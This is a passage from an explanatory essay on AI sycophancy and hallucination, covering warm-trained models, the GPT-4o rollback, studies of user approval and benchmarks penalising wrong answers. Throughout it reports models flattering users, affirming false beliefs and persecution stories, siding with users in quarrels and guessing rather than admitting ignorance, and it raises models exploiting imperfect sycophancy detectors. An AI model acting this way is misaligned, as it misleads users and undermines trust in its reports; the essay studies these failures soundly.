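| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The models got worse mainly where a kind person might also be tempted to soften the truth. For example, most models correctly reject the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, but one warm model called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026).

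Retraining a model on anything can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on knowledge. A company that relied on such tests would have missed the problem, much as OpenAI's offline tests failed to detect it in April 2025.

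The experiment doesn't prove that warmth must reduce accuracy, because its method was simple and companies may have better ones. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, of the kind a skilled therapist uses, but say it is an open question whether this would preserve both qualities.

### The users who wanted GPT‑4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5, a less flattering model, without warning users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how ChatGPT's forum on Reddit filled with complaints. Some people had lost a model their work depended on, and others something closer to a friend. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT‑4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Within three days of the launch, Altman had promised to bring GPT‑4o back.

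ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 10,000 upvotes came from roughly one user in 70,000. A protest gives more weight to people who care more, so it reveals attachments that are lost when an A/B test averages everyone's ratings equally. It also favours people who post online and people who pay. OpenAI restored GPT‑4o only for paying customers.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT‑4o on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure is hard to interpret. Free users couldn't choose GPT‑4o, and if one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Staying with the default model also doesn't show that somebody prefers it, since many people never change a setting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated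 that about 100,000 people still chose the model each day, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions of users a day, which would make that estimate several times larger.

The protesters did not save the model, but OpenAI said their feedback had directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, which came with more personality and a choice of tones such as "Friendly". The company could defend both its August and January decisions as listening to users, since in August it responded to how strongly some people felt and in January it cited how few they were.

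That leaves open whether OpenAI should have brought GPT‑4o back for the users who asked for it. Some were probably attached to the trait the company was trying to remove. Others used the model for creative work, or found it comforting without being misled. A request to bring back a model is no better than a thumbs-up at showing which group a user belongs to.

### Training against flattery

To make GPT‑5 less sycophantic, OpenAI used the same kind of training that had caused the problem. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to a passage from its technical report that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The essay *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT‑4o to 0.052 for GPT‑5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy became 69% less common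 for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

The essay's author welcomes this but worries that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. Shapira and colleagues raise a related problem with their own remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic, but applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and agreement is often implicit or conveyed by what the answer leaves out. A model trained hard against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

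In Dana's case, with approval at two-thirds of the total, the smallest sufficient penalty is 0.067, equal to the wrong answer's lead. It brings the share of wrong answers down from 49% to the original 20%, but no lower, because it only undoes what training added. The average approval score also falls, from 0.64 to 0.50. Any remedy that replaces a popular wrong answer with an unpopular right one will cause a similar drop, though Sharma and colleagues' tests suggest that explaining the correction well might reduce it. Shapira and colleagues proved their result mathematically and left the measurement of real drawbacks and benefits to later work.

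Making a model less flattering may also make it less responsive to new information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how readily models adopt a user's position with how readily they take up information from other sources. Remedies that reduced the first also reduced the second, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 for leading models and 0.90 for open ones (1 would be a perfect correlation). If Dana pastes in a letter showing that her bank has waived its late fees, she wants the assistant to revise its answer. A company that measures only how often its model gives in to users could mistake a failure to take in such evidence for honesty.

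Another approach is to replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria. This removes users' vanity from the ratings, but the criteria can still reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for 20 admirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on each set of rules and another on rules that favoured the opposite value. Models trained on the original rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rules. The gap is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both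 directions.

Some of the pressure to agree with users comes after training, so no reward signal will remove all of it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by seven points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT‑4o Mini, so a profile doesn't always make a model much more agreeable. The profiles were synthetic, and real ones may be vaguer. But OpenAI also noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

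There is little direct evidence of how much any of these remedies lowers user approval. The closest is a message to all OpenAI staff in October 2025, two months after the launch of GPT‑5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in it the head of ChatGPT warned of severe competition and said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. GPT‑5 differed from GPT‑4o in many ways, so we can't attribute its colder reception to reduced flattery alone.

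Letting users choose a friendlier tone can win back some of that approval, but it may also bring back some of the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm without retraining them, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, but it still reached 14 points for one model when users stated a false belief.

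## Do people prefer accurate assistants when they use them?

When an international survey by Coelho and Hale asked people what they want from AI, they named truthfulness more often than any other value (cited in Naveed and Fain, 2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*). OpenAI's users liked the version of GPT‑4o that flattered them, but they may still have wanted the truth and believed the flattery. To learn whether people reward accuracy itself, researchers have compared what people say they want with how they rate answers, and have let people talk to assistants that differ in how readily they agree.

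### Stated priorities and actual ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people stated their priorities and then rated AI answers. Participants scored the importance of different qualities from 0 to 100. Of the seven qualities analysed, "helpful and relevant" had the highest average, at 89.6, followed by "factual and informative" at 88.7. Each person then held about six conversations. In each, up to four AI models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 ratings in total.

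The strongest predictor of a high score was the answer's length, which the survey hadn't asked about. Among answers to the same message, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the message was associated with a score 3.7 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers about being an AI with one 2.1 points lower. These associations don't establish cause, and a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, so someone who sincerely wants facts but can't check them may end up rewarding length.

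Whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more depends on how you measure the quality, and Chen and colleagues tried three ways. The last column of the table gives the extra weight, in rating points, that people put on a quality when it ranked a standard deviation higher among their own priorities. This weight is an average over all seven qualities.

| Measure of a quality | How it works for "factual and informative" | Extra weight |
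|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Count the numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Many features of the text | Combine 12 features, including length, to predict how factual participants found an answer | 0.33 |
| Other people's opinion of the model | Average how factual other participants found the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

By the first measure, a count of numbers and capital letters, people's stated priorities were unrelated to their ratings. But that count is a poor way to detect facts, and it had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was. By the third measure, people who put a quality first gave higher scores to models that other people found strong on that quality, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's general reputation.

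The effect is still small compared with the 52-point range that one person's scores for answers to the same message typically spanned. More importantly, none of the three measures tests whether an answer was true. The study shows that people favored answers that looked factual to other people, who had no better way of checking.

Participants' specific requests were more informative than their general priorities. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A company that wants to know which answers its users will prefer may learn more from complaints like "this was too long" than from a survey in which nearly everybody says facts are important.

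Approval of human writing isn't a reliable guide to good reasoning either. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied votes on 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit in *Too Good to Be Real?*. Votes were more strongly associated with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing than with explicit reasoning, though none of these qualities determines whether an answer is right.

### An assistant that holds its ground

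Naveed and Fain created four versions of an assistant from the same model, GPT‑5.4‑mini, by changing its standing instructions. The *objective* version had to put accuracy before agreement, keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, and remain respectful. A mildly sycophantic version acknowledged the user's view before gently raising concerns, while a strongly sycophantic one agreed with the user even if that meant getting facts wrong. The *baseline* had no special instructions.

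The researchers ran the four versions through standard tests, then recruited 200 people to discuss policy with them and 198 others to write emails with their help.

| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when nobody argued | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct answers after a simulated user repeatedly pushed another view | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
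| Quarrels in which it told each side, separately, that it wasn't at fault | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Policy discussions that left the person less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average improvement in an email, out of 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The first two rows use different sets of questions, so the versions can be compared within each row, but the rows can't be compared with each other. All four versions had about the same amount of knowledge, but they differed in how much of it their answers still reflected after the user argued with them.

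In the policy study, each participant discussed three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants then rated the assistant on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version.

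Neither version with added sycophancy scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust, and the baseline had the highest average satisfaction and trust scores. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. But if the result holds, a company that pushes its model from ordinary agreeableness to outright flattery makes it much less accurate without making users like it more.

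One reason may be that the ordinary model was already so agreeable that there was little room to please users further. When a simulated user said that they really liked a poem or an argument, the ordinary model gave it warmer feedback in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 90% for the strongly sycophantic version.

The questions people discussed in the policy study had no right answers, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong ones. An assistant that challenges your support for a four-day week isn't more accurate than one that shares it. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy separately, in automated tests, and used the discussions to measure how much approval an assistant lost by disagreeing. They acknowledge that they can't say whether users would choose the less accurate assistant for a factual question. Someone who found the objective version tiresome when discussing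 plastic bags might still want it when asking about a drug interaction.

Disagreement had a more practical purpose in the writing study, where participants wrote one email to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and another to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from the assistant at least twice before revising their drafts. Users of the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for users of the mildly sycophantic one, so the objective version seems to have made people do a little more work. An AI grader scored the final emails without knowing which version each person had used, and found no significant difference. After allowing for the first drafts, any gap from the baseline was probably smaller than about 0.2 points out of 5.

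These emails were easy to write, and most adults could complain about headphones without expert help. Frank feedback might be more useful on a grant application. On this task, though, the grader detected no disadvantage for users who preferred the gentler assistant.

### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied a kind of advice where flattery can do more damage. They first tested 11 AI models and reported that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

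That figure is in percentage points, as the paper's chart shows, although it reads like a relative increase. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rates were 48 points higher on average, so they endorsed users about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did.

The paper's other comparison supports this reading. The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Human approval was 0% by design, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Stanford (2026) describes the 49% as an average over the general questions and the Reddit posts, and weighting 48 and 51 by the number of questions does give 49.

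Both comparisons have limitations. The 87% counts only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, and a typical model gave just 885 of those to the 3,027 general questions. The 0% baseline means that any disagreement with the forum counts as sycophancy, although a fair judge would sometimes disagree with Reddit. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid online workers as the human baseline. They tested models available by the summer of 2025, so current ones may score differently.

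In a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned which humans an AI should be compared with. In passages that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng points out that people flatter one another too, and that highly rated comments or expert advice may not resemble real social life. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right comparison depends on the role users expect the AI to play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the quarrel because people often see AI as a neutral source.

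The right standard for judging the reply depends on what Dana thinks she is using, which is Drucker's question again. Strangers on Reddit are a reasonable standard if she thinks she is getting an outside opinion on the quarrel with her sister, but her friends are a better one if she thinks she is talking to a friend. Her friends would probably be gentler with her, so a reply that is sycophantic by the strangers' standard could be ordinary by theirs. Cheng and colleagues say it is an open question whether a comparison with people close to the user would widen or narrow the gap.

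They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or took the forum's side against them. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The table compares people who talked to the agreeing AI in the third experiment with those who talked to the disagreeing one.

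| After the live conversation | Agreeing AI compared with disagreeing AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence and integrity | 8–9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

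The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined quarrels. Participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read the disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeing one.

So people preferred the adviser that made them less willing to make peace, but the live experiment, at least, didn't compare flattery with accuracy. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed the disagreeing AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the user had done, so it also condemned people who had behaved well. An accurate adviser would have agreed with some participants and not with others. The experiment had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

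A 9% advantage in quality isn't much over an AI that condemned everybody. The published differences imply that even that AI averaged roughly 5 out of 7 for quality and 4.7 for likelihood of reuse. The reuse rating also measures only intention, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone came back.

The most troubling result is that participants were about as likely to call the agreeing AI objective or unbiased as the disagreeing one. In the preprint's analysis of their written comments, 7% of those who had talked to the agreeing AI described it that way without being asked, compared with 8% for the disagreeing one. In another experiment, agreement swayed people more if they saw the adviser as objective. This fits the earlier model of readers who can't check a source. Participants may have wanted an honest opinion and believed they were getting one.

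### Is it the tone?

People may dislike the way assistants express disagreement rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain can't rule this out, because their instructions changed both the assistant's manner and its willingness to agree. The objective version fell furthest behind the baseline on respect, which might suggest that people disliked its manner. If so, developers could fix the manner and keep the accuracy.

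Cheng and colleagues tested one version of this idea in their first experiment with imagined quarrels, where some replies were warm and chatty and others were neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right, how willing they were to make peace, or how they rated the quality of the replies. Its only clear effect was on how moral the AI seemed, and that effect depended on whether the reply agreed with the person.

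Sun and Wang (2025) varied an assistant's friendliness and sycophancy in an experiment with 224 people and found that sycophancy made an already friendly assistant seem less authentic, which lowered trust in it. This may be another reason why extra sycophancy brought no benefit in Naveed and Fain's study.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), some of whom had earlier trained models to be warm, made the most careful attempt to hold tone constant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, they gave sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants identical instructions on tone and formatting. The assistants were meant to differ only in how they treated the user's views. People still found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than either of the others and felt that it understood them better.

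This makes it unlikely that tone is the whole explanation, but the two are hard to separate completely. The researchers made the neutral assistant by running its answers through a second step that removed validating and affirming language. Answers without such language may well feel colder, regardless of the instructions on tone.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers experiments on politics that separated agreement into one-sided facts and personal validation. Participants' enjoyment came mainly from the validation. If that holds more widely, an assistant could acknowledge why somebody feels as they do and still give them facts they don't like. Making the facts themselves welcome would be harder, because participants tended to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as biased.

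### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Users are unlikely to tire of flattery or see its consequences in a single conversation, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering, or had already done, something that might be unwise, so that automatic approval could do harm.

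Throughout the three weeks, people rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than the neutral and challenging ones, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as willing to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

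It did them little good outside the conversations. Compared with people who had the neutral assistant, they were no more humble about their own opinions and felt no better understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, but the time they spent with others didn't change.

In a separate study for the same paper, 228 people considered a problem of their own and rated what kinds of support they would want, either from an AI or from someone close to them. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from a person than from an AI, but valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both. People said they wanted AI to be closer to a knowledgeable adviser, yet they favored the assistant that validated them as a devoted friend would.

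In another study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or that it was easier to talk to than the challenging one. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

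This suggests that many people can tell the assistants apart and know which one they are choosing. After only three exchanges with each, 45.4% chose one of the less flattering assistants. A company that looked only at the most popular assistant would overlook a large minority with different tastes.

The wording of the question can also affect which answers people prefer. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users compared answers from ordinary models with answers from retrained versions. They favoured the ordinary models when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained versions more often, though not significantly more than half the time. A thumbs-up button records only immediate preferences, without inviting people to think about their own interests as the self-discovery question does.

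### Ratings of real conversations

All these people were taking part in research. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied what people do on their own, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Software sorted the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' moral judgements with the AI's, or lead users to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them when to send them. Distorted beliefs were the most common problem, and severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and other personal subjects.

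The researchers also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated, and found that those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than usual. This is the closest evidence to what a company would see in its own data, and it agrees with the experiments.

A few users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and told it "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. If they had given the draft a thumbs-up before sending it, that rating would still count in its favour. Most people who regret a message presumably never tell the assistant, so the data can't show how common such regret is.

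The ratings also have weaknesses. People who click thumbs up or down aren't typical users, and someone who asks an AI to write a love letter may be pleased just because the letter is good. The researchers measured the potential for harm and seldom knew whether any harm followed. They also acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to let somebody else decide. If so, these users got what they wanted, and any objection would have to be that it was against their interests.

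### When users can check

As with the unnecessary brake repairs described earlier, participants in the experiments on quarrels and policy never found out whether the advice was good. They also earned the same amount whichever assistant they preferred. Cheng and colleagues, for example, paid $4 for a 20-minute session, and participants' multiple-choice answers had no effect on their relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a bonus for completing all 12 conversations, so people had a reason to continue with an assistant even if they were tired of it.

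Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. Somebody with money at risk has more reason to want a correct answer than somebody filling in a survey. But a person whose marriage is failing may want reassurance more than a paid volunteer does, and in the Claude data, people appear to reward reassurance when the subject is their own life.

Users seem to treat sycophancy differently when they can see the mistakes it causes. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) gave some participants a version of ChatGPT built to be sycophantic and others the standard one. Participants had to use their version at first, but could then choose whether to continue, and they could check its answers. Those with the sycophantic version reported trusting it less and also showed less trust in their behavior. The programmers who compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow also tended to prefer the human answers, which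 were more often correct.

Even when a task has a right answer, sycophancy can still mislead beginners who don't know how to check their work. Naveed and Fain cite work by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help kept novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

Even a diligent user would need some time to find the better assistant. Suppose Dana asks two assistants factual questions and argues with both. One is right 81.9% of the time and the other 59.6%, the rates for Naveed and Fain's objective and baseline versions under pressure. If she looks up one answer from each, on different questions, there is about a 33% chance (0.819 × 0.404) that only the better assistant is right and about an 11% chance (0.181 × 0.596) that only the worse one is. In the remaining 56% of cases, both are right or both are wrong, and she learns nothing about which to prefer. She would have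 to check about 25 answers from each before the better assistant had a 95% chance of being ahead.

Someone who writes code and runs it every day can make twenty-five checks in a few weeks. Most people may never check that many answers about health or family. But Dana needs only one conversation to tell which assistant is more pleasant.

A better experiment would let people choose between assistants for their own work over several months, show some of them how often each assistant had been right, and record who switched. None of the studies described here did that. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, who doubt that the case against sycophancy is complete, are running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of it. Their results could show whether approval stops rising once an assistant is as agreeable as an ordinary one, as Naveed and Fain's ratings suggest,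 or whether some users would be happier with less sycophancy.

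## Should an assistant guess when users expect an answer?

The two assistants that Dana compared always gave her an answer, right or wrong. An accurate assistant sometimes has to say that it doesn't know, which researchers call *abstention*. Users may not like this, because they came for an answer. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, refusals and disclaimers scored lower. Users who can't check an answer also can't tell when it is a guess.

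### Why tests encourage guessing

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

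Later training could teach the model to abstain on questions it can't reliably answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because developers judge models by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of them right and scores 70, despite giving 30 false answers. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine used this kind of grading. The tenth gave some credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained made-up facts.

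Training on users' approval causes at least some flattery, but guessing can arise without any user feedback. A developer who responds to flattery by giving correctness more weight in the combined reward could make guessing worse if the correctness signal scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer. This is an argument about incentives, though, and doesn't measure how much test scores influence what developers do.

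### When an answer is worth giving

Kalai and colleagues propose grading with a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If Dana asks whether her bank allows a grace period on late payments, and the assistant is 60% sure that it does, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the assistant should abstain. With no penalty for errors, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6, and even an answer with a 1% chance of being right beats abstaining.

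Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT and GRE exams once used. Kalai and colleagues suggest changing the tests that developers already compete on, because a special hallucination test has little effect if every other test rewards guessing. They also suggest stating the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. If the threshold is hidden, no model is best in general unless it is always right, because guessing more often helps a model's score when the penalty for errors is small and hurts it when the penalty is large.

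### How often do models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search.

The firm's *hallucination rate* is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT‑6.2 Astra in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October.

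A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of answers are wrong. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model gets right, and a more accurate model has fewer questions left to guess on. The approximate counts below follow from Artificial Analysis' accuracy figures, hallucination rates and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones). They include Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last two columns apply Kalai and colleagues' rule with thresholds of 75% and 90%.

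| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score if an error costs 3 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 43 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 42 | 30 |

Fable's counts imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, higher than Opus's, but Fable gives fewer wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly. GPT‑6.2 Astra is second to Fable in accuracy, which implies that it gives between 12 and 21 wrong answers per 100.

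Which model is best depends on the penalty for an error. Fable wins easily if there is no penalty, three of the models are about level if an error loses 3 points, and Argon wins if it loses 9. Kalai and colleagues describe this trade-off. The models might have declined to answer more often if they had been told about the 9-point penalty, so the last column doesn't show how well Fable or Opus could do with clear instructions.

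The rate is an imperfect measure of guessing because it counts sincere mistakes as well as bluffs and leaves out lucky guesses, which count toward accuracy. A low rate isn't impressive by itself. LFM3‑1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a model that always abstained would score zero.

Companies' own figures can be very different from independent ones. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT‑6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis puts the same model's rate at 50%. The definitions must differ, and Artificial Analysis's figure covers only the questions the model missed, so none of these figures measures how often the assistant will mislead Dana about her bank.

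### Thinking harder, guessing more

Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before they answer. More effort usually helps. GPT‑6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's general index rises from 43 at the lowest setting to 57 at the highest. But Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate also rises, from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high. One possible reason is that a model can work out a proof by reasoning but can't work out a fact it doesn't know, such as someone's birthday, so more reasoning mostly produces a more plausible guess.

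A user who raises the effort setting to be safe may therefore get more guesses, though perhaps more right answers too. For the same reason, a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the effort setting. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures above are for maximum effort, while the Gemini figures are for "high", which was the top setting for Argon.

Developers can change these rates a great deal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% on the benchmark's first version, and its later Gemini 4 Argon scores 4% on the current one. OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT‑6 Astra to 59% for GPT‑6.2 Astra, even though OpenAI researchers helped make the case against guessing.

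Tests now put somewhat less pressure on developers to build models that guess. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% in the firm's general index, and avoiding wrong answers 5%. Guessing now has a downside for a developer who wants to top the ranking, but most of the index still consists of tests that give no credit for an honest "I don't know."

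### How users respond to doubt

An assistant can also answer and admit some doubt. The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it feared looking ignorant. An AI company might have the same fear, but the evidence doesn't entirely support it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and task accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites the Xu study as finding that trust rose when the model expressed medium uncertainty.

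Other results are less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate.

I suspect the word "reliable" explains much of the difference.

Suppose an assistant gives Dana ten answers, three of them wrong. If it adds "I may be mistaken" to all ten, she trusts them all a little less and doesn't know which to check. If it adds the warning to only four, including the three wrong ones, she can catch every error by checking those four.

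Even a well-placed warning helps only if the user has another way to find the answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also covers work by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly accepted an AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

The form of the warning matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared several formats:

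- Uncertainty marked on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often overall.
- A single rating for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers.
- Uncertainty attached to the relations within an answer led them to click fewer links and search the web less, although they didn't agree with the AI any more often.

People in the last group may have relied on the labels instead of checking. Citations carry a similar risk. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the sources barely support the claim. A company that chose between these formats based only on user trust could easily pick one that leaves users worse at catching mistakes.

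### The price of being wrong

How confident an assistant should be before it answers depends on how much harm an error would do the user. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer when its confidence exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). When Dana wants names for a dog-walking business, a bad suggestion wastes a second of her time. If that does a twentieth as much harm as a good name does good, the threshold is about 5%, and the assistant should suggest nearly anything. If she asks whether two medicines are safe together and an error would do 99 times as much harm as a right answer would do good, the threshold is 99%.

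A wrong guess in programming often does little damage, because a test can catch it. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might not work can be useful when coding new features. Wrong guesses do much more damage in law. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research with invented cases that they had believed were real. A legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to any work with a material hallucination, however good the rest is.

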